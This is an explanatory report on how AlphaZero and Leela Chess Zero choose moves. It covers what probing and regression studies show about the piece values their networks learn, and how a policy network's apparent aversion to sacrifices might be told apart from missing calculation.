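# Material and sacrifice in the policy networks of self-play game engines: learned preference, calculation and search

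## How a self-play engine chooses a move

Chess engines such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero choose their moves with a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. The search then plays out continuations, concentrating on moves with a high probability, and the engine plays the move that the search visited most. The network learns only from self-play, meaning games the engine plays against itself. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, and Leela is an open-source project based on its design.

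In some positions, White can win by giving up a rook, because Black has to capture it and checkmate follows. Without search, the network may still put its highest probability on a quiet king move. The position may be too hard for the network, so that its computation never reaches the checkmate. Another possibility is that the computation reaches the checkmate but is outweighed by a general tendency towards safe moves, which the network could well have learned because giving away a rook usually loses. Either explanation would account for the king move, so the move alone can't show which is correct. The tendency would be a *learned preference*, which holds across many positions. *Look-ahead* is computation within a single pass through the network that represents particular future moves and uses them.

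*Material* means the pieces each side has, which players usually count in pawns: three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. In a *sacrifice*, a player lets their material balance fall below its starting value to gain something else, often an attack on the king. *Forcing moves* (checks, captures and direct threats) leave the opponent few replies, while *quiet moves* leave many. Older engines had piece values built in. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, scored positions with handcrafted features that included material point values. AlphaZero starts with the rules but no piece values, so anything its network encodes about the value of a rook is learned.

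### The training loop

Silver and colleagues write the network as a function, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ is the set of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The *policy network* produces p, which gives each legal move a probability, called its *move prior*. The *value head* produces v, an estimate of the game's result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The parameters start out random, so the engine plays randomly at first.

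Before every move of a self-play game, the engine runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions from the current one. Each iteration starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every position s on the way it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

until it arrives somewhere new. Q(s,a) is the average of all the evaluations the search has collected below that move, so this term draws the search back to moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for moves that may deserve more attention. It is proportional to the prior P(s,a). It shrinks as N(s,a), the number of visits to the move, goes up, and it grows again slowly while the visits go to other moves, because the square root runs over the visits to all moves b in the position. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus against Q. Braun (2026), in *Engineering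 Efficient Self-Play Chess*, who trained a small engine of this type in two and a half days on one eight-GPU machine, kept c at 1.5. In Leela it rises slowly with the number of visits, according to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

Some invented numbers help here. Take c = 1.5 and a position in which the search has already spent 100 visits, so that the square root is 10. A move with a prior of 0.40 and 59 visits gets a bonus of 1.5 × 0.40 × 10 / 60, which is 0.10. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.02 gets 0.30. With a prior of 0.40, that same unvisited move would get 6, far more than any difference in Q could offset, and the search would go there at once. A low prior therefore never rules a move out, though it can delay the discovery of a sacrifice considerably. (An unvisited move has no average yet, so the search uses a placeholder for Q. In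 Braun's engine it lies somewhat below the estimate for the position itself.)

When an iteration reaches a new position, the network runs on it once. The policy network supplies priors for the next moves. The search adds the value estimate to the average for each move along the path, flipping its sign at every *ply* (a single move by one side) because a good position for one player is bad for the other. Checkmates and draws by rule get their exact scores without the network. In Braun's example, the network at first favours a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply, so the average for that move drops and the remaining visits go to something safer.

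The policy network then learns from the visits. If 480 of 600 visits at the root went to one move, the training target for that move is a probability of 0.8. The value head learns from the result of the game, z, which serves as the target for every position that occurred in it. Silver and colleagues put both into one loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

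The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy p equals the visit shares π. The third keeps the parameters from growing large, and its coefficient c is unrelated to the c used in the search. The updated network then plays the next games. Its better priors and values let the same amount of search produce better training targets.

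This loss has no term for material. A rook affects training only through game results and how the search distributes its visits. The policy is always trained to match the search's distribution over moves, not the result of the game. During self-play, the engine adds random noise to the priors at the root and picks some moves at random, with probability proportional to their visit counts, so that games differ and unlikely moves are sometimes tried. In competition, it does neither and plays the most visited move.

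AlphaZero was trained with 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each and overtook Stockfish at chess about four hours into training. It searched roughly 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. This gap suggests how heavily AlphaZero depends on its network to direct the search to the right moves.

### Leela's networks

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, began as a chess version of Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program Leela Zero. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, the Stockfish co-author Gary Linscott started the project to build an engine like AlphaZero, using distributed training instead of DeepMind's hardware. The project publishes its networks, so researchers can examine their internals. Most of the evidence on learned preferences in chess comes from these networks.

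Lc0's early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. In a convolutional network, each step combines a square's information with that of its neighbours, so information from the far side of the board takes many steps to arrive. According to the project's *Transformer Progress* (2024), these networks had trouble with ideas that involve distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. Lc0 therefore moved to transformers, the architecture behind language models, in which any square can use information from any other directly.

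T82, which Sandmann and colleagues document in detail, is the transformer most relevant to this report. It has about 95 million parameters and treats the 64 squares of the board the way a language model treats words. Its input includes the current position, the seven before it, and facts such as castling rights. Each square enters as a list of 768 numbers, which a stack of 15 *layers* updates in turn. The values at any point in the stack are the network's *activations*.

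A layer works in two stages. In the first, *attention*, each square takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the squares, with weights that depend on what is on the board. T82 has 24 attention heads per layer, which run in parallel with different weights. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network transforms each square's numbers separately. Both stages add their output to the existing numbers instead of replacing them, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Researchers can try to interpret the network's intermediate layers because the output of earlier layers is, at least in principle, still in the total. T82 rescales the total after every addition, which makes the intermediate layers harder to interpret properly.

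After the last layer, separate output heads, which are unrelated to the attention heads, turn the same 64 lists of numbers into predictions. The policy head scores every pair of origin and destination squares, discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the search uses the win probability minus the loss probability. A third head estimates how many moves remain in the game. The policy and value heads work from the same representation of the position because they share all the layers below them, but their predictions can still conflict.

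Leela's newer networks follow the same plan on a larger scale. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the general architecture. The architecture's main addition to a standard transformer is a component that compresses the whole position into a short summary and uses it to adjust the attention weights, so that a rook's square attends along ranks and files. T82's Smolgen module does much the same. The largest Chessformer has 191 million parameters. Monroe and colleagues trained it on stored self-play games from an earlier Leela run that used 600 search nodes per move, so it learned to reproduce another network's search. In the full engine, it added over 100 Elo compared with a convolutional network of similar size, and Leela configurations with Chessformer networks won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

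### Strength without search

Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and only the differences between them are meaningful. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent. The other common measure is how well a network solves *puzzles*, positions with one clearly best line. This line, in which both sides play their best moves, is the *principal variation*. Most studies use 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected from the free chess site Lichess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. A network solves a puzzle only if it finds every one of the solver's moves, though later studies also accept a different route to checkmate.

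A network can choose a move without search in two ways. It can play the move with the highest prior, which takes one pass through the network. Or it can run the value head on the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best value, which takes one pass per move and amounts to looking one ply ahead. The table compares both methods with an engine that searches.

| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved | Source |
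|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | policy only | 2292 | 88.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | value after each move | 2418 | 95.9% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, convolutional | policy only | 2096 | 82.1% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela, largest Chessformer | policy only | 2374 | 93.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
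| Leela, largest Chessformer | value after each move | 2466 | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |

(Ruoss and colleagues list T82 as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. The numbers fit, but it is the transformer with 768-number activations and 15 layers.)

These networks play weakest when they use the policy alone, and full search makes them much stronger. On a separate scale based on Stockfish 13, Braun measured his 6-million-parameter network at 1,658 Elo without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 searches add about 800 Elo, roughly the same gain as going from 100 to 100,000.

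Nobody knows precisely how strong a rating of 2374 is in human terms. Ruoss and colleagues trained their own transformer on Stockfish's evaluations, and without search it earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest three reasons for the gap. Programs play on in lost positions where humans would resign, and the agent sometimes failed to finish off a won game. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on a common scale. Programs may also punish the agent's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

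Ruoss and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues both used the figure of 2299 to fix the scale of their tournaments. Sandmann and colleagues then took T82's resulting rating of 2292 as the anchor for a tournament in which their own copy of T82 scored 2268. The absolute ratings in this literature therefore all depend on how one program did against other programs on Lichess. The differences between networks are much more reliable. Sandmann and colleagues also put T82's policy on Lichess, again playing only against programs. Its ratings in October 2026 were 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, so the rating varies by about 200 points with the time control.

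Some authors call these networks grandmaster-level. Lin and colleagues (2026) do so in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, a study of BT4, a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 32 attention heads. BT4's policy won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100, a good result from a very small sample. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), who worked with the same network in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence does not justify the label. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and no one has tested such a network at classical time controls. "Master" seems a fair description for now.

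Miłosz and colleagues also measured how the policy's accuracy falls as checkmates get longer. BT4 solved 99.9 per cent of positions with a checkmate in one move, 92.6 per cent with a checkmate in three and 58.0 per cent with a checkmate in five. They then continued its training by self-play without search, which raised puzzle accuracy by about a percentage point and playing strength by at most 17 Elo. Training the network directly on puzzle solutions instead raised its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but lowered its playing strength by about 258 Elo. They attributed the loss to the choice of positions, because puzzles are a poor sample of the positions that arise in a network's own games, and a policy that fits puzzles better can be less accurate in all other positions.

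## Material: what networks learn about the worth of pieces

A player's *material balance* is the total value of their pieces minus the total value of the opponent's. With the usual values, a player who has a rook against a bishop is two pawns ahead. AlphaZero's training loss contains no such sum, yet studies of self-play networks often conclude that they encode material. This can mean three things. Material is *decodable* if a researcher can calculate it from the network's activations. The network *uses* material if changing its internal estimate of the balance, and nothing else, would change its output. Material is *decisive* in a position if the outcome would have been different without it, for instance if the policy would have ranked another move first. A network can use material even when it isn't decisive. For example, if the value of a rook lowers the probability of a sacrifice from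 0.70 to 0.60, the sacrifice is still the top move.

Decodability is the weakest of these claims, because the input almost gives the piece counts directly. AlphaZero's input includes twelve 64-square grids, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Adding up a player's rook grid gives the number of rooks, so a formula with fixed weights can calculate the material balance from the input alone. The formula would work equally well on the input of a network that only predicts whose turn it is, a task for which material is irrelevant.

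### Probing AlphaZero

A *probe* is a small model trained to read one piece of information, or concept, from a network's activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to find out when concepts appear during training and in which layers. They saved copies of a 20-layer convolutional network over a million training steps and fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer of each copy. Each probe was a weighted sum of one layer's 16,384 activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and 116 of their own.

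McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They scored probes for numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. For comparison, they also probed the raw input and an untrained network, since only an improvement over both can come from what the network has learned.

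In the longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), probes could, as expected, predict each side's piece count from the input and from every layer at every point in training. The difference between the two sides became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers, even though it is also just a sum over the input. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which limits how many activations a probe can draw on. If they are right, the trained network represents the balance in a small number of activations. Training has little reason to build a compact summary that nothing later depends on, so this would be better evidence than the piece counts that the network uses the balance, though still indirect.

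Stockfish 8's own material score adjusts the piece count for the position. After about 100,000 training steps, the probes predict this score well from early layers but much worse from later ones. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or they may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

A linear probe can score poorly on material even when the network still encodes it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, although the reconstruction shows that the information was there. A probe that was itself a small neural network detected the queen much more accurately.

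McGrath and colleagues' results include one feature that can be decoded from AlphaZero but that the network seems not to use when evaluating positions. This is Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. Probes can recover it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it has almost no weight in predicting the network's evaluation.

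### Reading piece values off the value head

Predicting the evaluation requires a different method, which starts from the output instead of the activations. McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce the value head's output v from piece counts alone, using the formula

v ≈ tanh(w_P·d_P + w_N·d_N + w_B·d_B + w_R·d_R + w_Q·d_Q + b)

Here d_P is the player's number of pawns minus the opponent's, and the other four differences are the same for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the range of v. Fitting the formula means adjusting the weights w and the constant b to bring its predictions as close as possible to the value head's outputs over 100,000 positions, all with at least one nonzero difference.

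Suppose the fit gives invented weights of 0.15 for a pawn, 0.46 for a knight, 0.50 for a bishop, 0.84 for a rook and 1.43 for a queen, with b = 0. A player with a rook against a bishop has d_R = 1 and d_B = −1, so the sum is 0.34 and the predicted value is tanh(0.34), or about 0.33. If the same player is also a pawn down, the prediction falls to 0.19. Dividing every weight by the pawn's gives values in pawns, so a rook is worth 0.84 / 0.15 = 5.6. Because tanh flattens out, an extra rook raises the prediction from 0 to 0.69 in an otherwise level position, but only from 0.89 to 0.98 for a player who is already a queen ahead.

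The fitted piece values came close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's evaluation terms (material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space) to see which predict the value head at each stage of training. In the preprint, material comes into use at about 16,000 steps. In the published version, which averages over three training runs, its weight is already distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. Both versions place most of the learning between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, so 16,000 is best understood as roughly the point where material starts to have a large weight. King safety, threats and mobility become important only from about 32,000 steps.

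Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, reached a similar conclusion by comparing games between networks from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The 32,000-step version, which he thought had a solid grasp of material, won all 100 games between the two. In pairings from later in training, he saw the stronger version launch sacrificial attacks that the weaker one underestimated, and later still accept sacrifices and defend successfully. The networks apparently learned piece values before they learned when to depart from them.

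"Use" has a weaker meaning in this study than in the definition above. The regression shows that evaluations rise and fall with material across many positions. But a player with an extra queen usually also has more mobility and attacking chances, and a network that responded only to those would still produce a large weight for the queen. AlphaZero's value head seems unlikely to ignore material, given how close the fitted values are to the conventional ones. However, the study did not test whether changing the network's internal estimate of material would change its evaluation, and McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure only correlation.

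### Piece values under other rules

If a network learns piece values from the game, those values should change when the rules do. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on classical chess and nine variants, using the same settings each time. For each set of rules, they generated 10,000 self-play games at one second per move. They then fitted the tanh formula to the game results (−1, 0 or 1) rather than to the value head's predictions. The table gives some of the resulting values, in pawns.

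| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may also move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere ("Torpedo") | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for classical chess are close to the textbook ones. In the variants with more mobile pawns, the other pieces are worth less, mostly because values are measured in pawns and the pawns are stronger. When pawns can move sideways, a knight or bishop is worth about two pawns, and Tomašev and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero often traded one for two pawns.

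The exchanges are important because the regression alone is weak evidence about the network. It describes games that the full engine played with search, and an extra rook would help a player win even if no part of the network represented its value. The table does show that self-play results contain the information a network would need to learn piece values, and that this information depends on the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human games.

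### Worth in context

All these values are averages. A bishop stuck behind its own pawns is worth less than one on an open diagonal, and a strong network presumably has to account for this. Two recent studies tried to measure what individual pieces are worth in a given position.

In *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026), the value of a piece is the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when the piece disappears from the board:

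v_x = E(P) − E(P without x)

Tang and colleagues calculated this for about 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games of 2023, and for a similar number from Magnus Carlsen's games. They then trained networks to predict the calculated values. Given only a piece's type, colour and square, a network was off by an average of 77.99 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) on the 2023 games. Adding a summary of the whole board cut the error by 16 per cent, to 65.45. On Carlsen's games, the error fell from 83.19 to 72.67. Context probably matters more than these improvements suggest, because the summary left out whose turn it was and the larger network that used it overfitted its training data.

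Two positions each had a black bishop on g7. The network with the board summary valued the bishop at 453 centipawns in the position where White's pawns blocked its diagonal and at 950 in the one where it supported an attack. The simpler network valued it at 539 in both. The value of a sacrificed piece can therefore be far from its textbook value, which matters for any test that counts sacrifices in fixed units.

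Averaging the removal values gives 3.29 pawns for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the rook and queen values are low because recent Stockfish versions tie their evaluation to the chances of winning. Once a player has lost a knight's worth of material, further losses change those chances less and less. Unlike the tanh formula, simple removal does not correct for this flattening. It also treats each piece separately, although taking one away can change what the others are worth.

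Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors, address this last problem. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies them to Stockfish 17.1, after converting the engine's evaluation into a probability that White wins. The method starts with only the two kings on the board, adds the other pieces one at a time, and records how much each changes the probability. A piece's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders of adding the pieces.

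In another example, again with invented numbers, White has a queen and a rook and Black has only a king. The probability is 0.50 with kings alone, 0.95 with the rook, 0.97 with the queen and 0.99 with both. Removing the queen from the full position lowers the probability by only 0.04, because the rook is enough to win. The queen's Shapley value is the average of 0.47 (when it is added first) and 0.04 (when it is added second), or 0.255. The rook's is 0.235, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.49.

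In one of Spinnato's examples, a trapped black rook contributes 0.32 to Black's side and a free white rook 0.56 to White's. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it blocks a checkmate. The paper gives illustrative positions but no error figures. The number of possible boards doubles with every piece, so the practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings. Many of these boards could never arise in a game, and a Shapley value is an average over them, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the piece left the board now. Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela, but only on one position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish valued a white rook well above the black queen, while Leela gave them about equal importance.

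Neither method can separate a general sense of what pieces are worth from calculation. Tang and colleagues had Stockfish search to a depth of 20, and Spinnato gave it a tenth of a second for each altered board. With either method, a knight may get a high value because it stands on a good square or because it gives checkmate four moves later.

### Stockfish's evaluation network

There is also evidence of how Stockfish's network evaluates positions without search. Since version 12, the engine has used a small network called NNUE, which evaluates positions for a conventional search and has no policy output. Part of the network passes a learned value for each piece on each square to the output after a single layer. AlphaZero's design has no such direct route from material to the output, so Stockfish's network may well depend on material more than AlphaZero's or Leela's.

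*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared this network with Stockfish's older handwritten evaluation on 100,000 positions. In both, piece values were close to the textbook ones, and the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the endgame approached. The paper also used Shapley values to divide the explained variation in the evaluations among 13 handwritten concepts. Material had the largest share by far, at 0.412 for the network and 0.573 for the handwritten evaluation. King safety's share was 0.019 for the network and 0.086 for the handwritten evaluation, apparently because the network assesses king safety differently.

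The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact shares. The network's shares add up to about 0.75, but Pálsson and Björnsson also report that the same concepts explain less than half of the variation in its evaluations. By either figure, a good part of the network's evaluation lies outside the handwritten concepts. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was better, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the network was often right about forks, attacks on the king and pawns about to promote.

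In their later study, Pálsson and Björnsson tested directly whether a decodable concept is also useful. They retrained Stockfish's network several times, each time without the positions that contained a particular concept, and played each version against the normal one for 9,000 games. Leaving out positions where only one side had a queen lowered the network's rating by 31.6 Elo. The drop was 21.7 for positions where only one side had a pair of bishops and 10.0 for those where only one side had a pair of knights. Leaving out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, chosen as an irrelevant concept, made no significant difference.

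Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair in the normal network almost equally well, although one pair was worth twice as much Elo as the other. Across all six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo cost was about 0.7. Replacing probe accuracy with the drop in a neural probe's accuracy after retraining raised the correlation to 0.92. Six concepts are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the bishop and knight pairs show that probe accuracy can't be used as a measure of a concept's importance.

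The network trained without positions in which only one side has a queen still valued the queen at only about half a pawn less than normal, so it must have learned most of the value from other positions. Removing positions can also remove related information, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge, so the Elo losses may not be due to the named concept alone. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that what a chess network learns about material improves its play.

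### From evaluating positions to choosing moves

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the evaluation of positions or the results of games. The policy network has a different task, which is to compare the legal moves in one position, and the current material balance is the same for all of them. The policy head turns the score ℓ_a of each move a into a probability with the formula

P(a) = exp(ℓ_a) / Σ exp(ℓ_b)

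where the sum runs over all legal moves b. If being a rook ahead adds 2 to every score, the extra factor exp(2) appears above and below the line and cancels. The balance can influence the choice only by affecting some moves more than others, for example by favouring exchanges when the player is ahead. A preference for keeping material needs different information, namely what each move stands to win or lose. None of the probes described here measured that for every legal move. A few of AlphaZero's came closer, such as the one for whether the player can capture the opponent's queen.

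The policy and value heads share their layers, so any information about material that the value head uses is also available to the policy, but the policy doesn't necessarily follow it. McGrath and colleagues found that the policy can prefer a move much more strongly than the position seems to justify. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts today consider about equally good. Two AlphaZero training runs gave one of them about 90 per cent of the probability, and two others gave the other reply more than 85 per cent. A small difference in value, or an accident of training, can evidently become a strong preference over moves. Piece values from the value head are therefore a poor guide to how strongly the policy avoids losing a piece.

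AlphaZero's policy adopted standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, shortly after the value head had learned most of what it would learn about material. McGrath and colleagues think the network needed piece values before it could recognise good openings. Their explanation is plausible, but many other concepts emerged in the same period.

Researchers need to test claims about material in the policy with experiments on moves. To show that the network represents how much material each legal move wins or loses, they would have to recover these amounts with a probe. The probe would have to be more accurate on the trained network than on the input or an untrained network. To show that the policy uses this information, they would have to alter it inside the network and check that the priors of the affected moves change as predicted, and that random alterations of the same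 size have less effect. Material would be decisive in positions where the alteration changes the top move.

McGrath and colleagues explain in the preprint that such experiments are difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacking piece, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, in which case its output means little.

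Behavioural tests can narrow the question first. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They probed the network for patterns that Hex players learn and built 100 test positions for each pattern. For most patterns, the player to move in these positions can win only by responding to the pattern correctly. They tested the policy alone and the full search separately, and the search succeeded earlier in training. They did not test whether errors in the network's representation of a pattern cause errors in play.

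A similar test for material could pair positions where a player should keep a piece with nearly identical ones where giving it up wins. A policy with a strong preference for material would do well on the first position in each pair and badly on the second, but so would a policy that couldn't calculate the winning line. Telling them apart therefore also requires evidence from inside the network.

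## Sacrifice: what a learned bias against it would be

To test whether a policy network is biased against sacrifices, researchers have to decide which moves count as sacrifices. The grandmaster Rudolf Spielmann distinguished two kinds in *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess* (1935). In a *sham sacrifice*, the player gives up material but can calculate a line that wins it back or ends in checkmate. In a *real sacrifice*, the player gives up material for a lasting advantage, such as more active pieces or an exposed enemy king, and can't calculate whether it will be enough.

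Experiments need a rule that a program can apply to thousands of positions. Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as involving a sacrifice if the solver's material balance drops below its starting value along the principal variation. The rule doesn't account for Spielmann's distinction or for what the player would have lost anyway.

In one of their puzzles, a white rook stands on a diagonal between the two queens. The rook captures on g7 with check, and Black takes it. The diagonal is now open, so White's queen takes Black's. If the rook captured a pawn, White's material balance relative to the start is +1 after the first move, −4 after Black's reply and +5 at the end. The balance is negative only after Black's reply, so the rule has to include the opponent's moves to classify this line as a sacrifice. Including them also makes the rule count some ordinary trades as sacrifices, which no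 player would do. For example, if Black takes a knight and White recaptures, White's balance drops for one ply.

The table applies both definitions to this puzzle and some other cases.

| Case | Balance relative to the start | Spielmann | Working rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook given up for a queen one move later | +1, −4, +5 | sham | sacrifice |
| Rook given up for a bishop to get a better position | −5, −2, then no change | real | sacrifice |
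| Trapped bishop takes a pawn before it is lost | +1, −2 | neither | sacrifice |
| Opponent starts an even trade of knights | −3, 0 | neither | sacrifice |
| Bishop offered, opponent declines | 0 throughout | sham or real | no sacrifice |

Strong engines also play exchange sacrifices, in which a player gives up a rook for a bishop or knight. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Whole-board play!* (2025), picks out an example from a championship final between Stockfish and Leela. The trapped bishop is the most misleading case. Taking a pawn with it before it is lost leaves the player two pawns down instead of three, so the move saves material. A better rule would compare the line with the player's best alternative instead of the starting position. Borderline cases also depend on piece values. A bishop for three pawns is an even trade if a bishop is worth 3 and a small sacrifice if it is worth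 3.33, the value Tomašev and colleagues estimated from AlphaZero's games.

Most sacrifices in puzzles must be sham, because a real sacrifice, whose compensation nobody can calculate, is rarely the one clearly best line. The rule also treats sacrifices of any size alike. In one puzzle, for example, the player gives up a pawn to win a queen, and in another the player gives up a queen for checkmate.

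### AlphaZero's sacrifices

AlphaZero is well known for real sacrifices. DeepMind's article *AlphaZero*, published in 2018 with the engine's full evaluation, describes an engine that seems to value material less than is usual in modern chess and gives it up early for gains that come much later. *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), a book about AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, has a chapter on sacrifices "for time, space and damage" and describes many of them as made for long-term positional advantage.

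The Spectator's *Game changer* (2019), a review of the book, gives the opening moves of a 2017 game in which AlphaZero played White against Stockfish. On move 6, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to d5 and Stockfish captured it, which put AlphaZero's material balance at −1. AlphaZero recaptured on move 7, returning the balance to 0. Stockfish's knight took a second pawn on move 8, and AlphaZero was still a pawn down at move 15. The review marks Stockfish's fifteenth move as new, which suggests that the pawn sacrifice was already known. AlphaZero had no access to earlier games, so it must have found the idea independently.

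AlphaZero's sacrifices may be partly due to how it evaluates positions. Conventional engines express their evaluations in pawns, while AlphaZero estimates its expected score, as *How AlphaZero Wins* points out. The article also wrongly attributes the sacrifices to random games that AlphaZero plays out from the position, when the evaluations come from the value head. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaZero's developers, explains in Sadler and Regan's book that averaging many evaluations makes the search robust to errors in any one of them. A real sacrifice can therefore score well if most continuations look promising, even if none wins by force.

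These games are good evidence against a blanket aversion to sacrifices in the full engine, but much weaker evidence about the policy network. AlphaZero played them with search, which examines millions of positions in a minute and can find many moves to which the policy gives a low prior. Self-play searches typically use only hundreds of iterations per move, so a sacrifice that takes a million positions to find would rarely appear in the policy's training targets.

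AlphaZero could also sacrifice often but still too rarely, and its games don't show how many good sacrifices it passed over. A policy that readily gives up a pawn for activity might still undervalue a rook sacrifice that leads to checkmate only through a specific line. Finally, The Spectator reports that the book compares AlphaZero's style to that of the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who attacked and sacrificed while keeping his own king safe. An engine can evidently give king safety a lot of weight and material relatively little, so a preference for "safe" moves doesn't necessarily indicate a bias against sacrifices.

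### Three explanations for a missed sacrifice

In another of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Black can win by capturing on g4 with a rook, although White can then take the rook. Stockfish evaluates Black as about six pawns ahead after the capture, but T82's policy gives it a probability of only 12 per cent. The policy gives 40 per cent to a check with the same rook and 23 per cent to a quiet rook move, although Stockfish evaluates the position as about level after either. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistake to a safety prior against piece sacrifices. The network's preferred move is a check, so at least in this position it isn't just avoiding forcing moves. But there are three possible explanations for the low probability.

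One possible explanation is *missing calculation*, in which the network does not calculate what happens after White takes the rook and so treats the sacrifice like any other move that loses a rook. If so, researchers should find no trace of the later moves in its activations, and altering the activations for the squares involved should have no particular effect on the sacrifice's probability. The policy should also give winning sacrifices about the same probability as similar-looking ones that fail. The network might still play the rest of the line correctly once the rook is gone, because there is less left to calculate.

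Alternatively, the network may have some evidence that the sacrifice wins, but too little to justify a high probability. Most moves that give up a rook are bad, so a low probability could be right on average even if it is wrong here. If this *justified caution* is the explanation, sacrifices given a probability of 12 per cent should turn out to be best about 12 per cent of the time.

Under an *excess penalty*, the network lowers the probability of a sacrifice further than its evidence warrants, including in positions where its own calculation finds the win. Sacrifices that it gives a 12 per cent probability would then be the best move considerably more than 12 per cent of the time. Of the three explanations, only this one describes a bias in the sense of a systematic error.

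The value head provides only limited evidence of an excess penalty. Sandmann and colleagues studied 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 97 per cent of them, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's top move. However, it evaluates each move after it has been played, when the position is one ply closer to the win. In the original position, it gives on average a 21.6 per cent chance of winning and a 36.3 per cent chance of losing. After the correct move, the chance of winning rises to 75.6 per cent. The network can therefore recognise most of these wins after the sacrifice has been played, but this doesn't show that it had found them beforehand.

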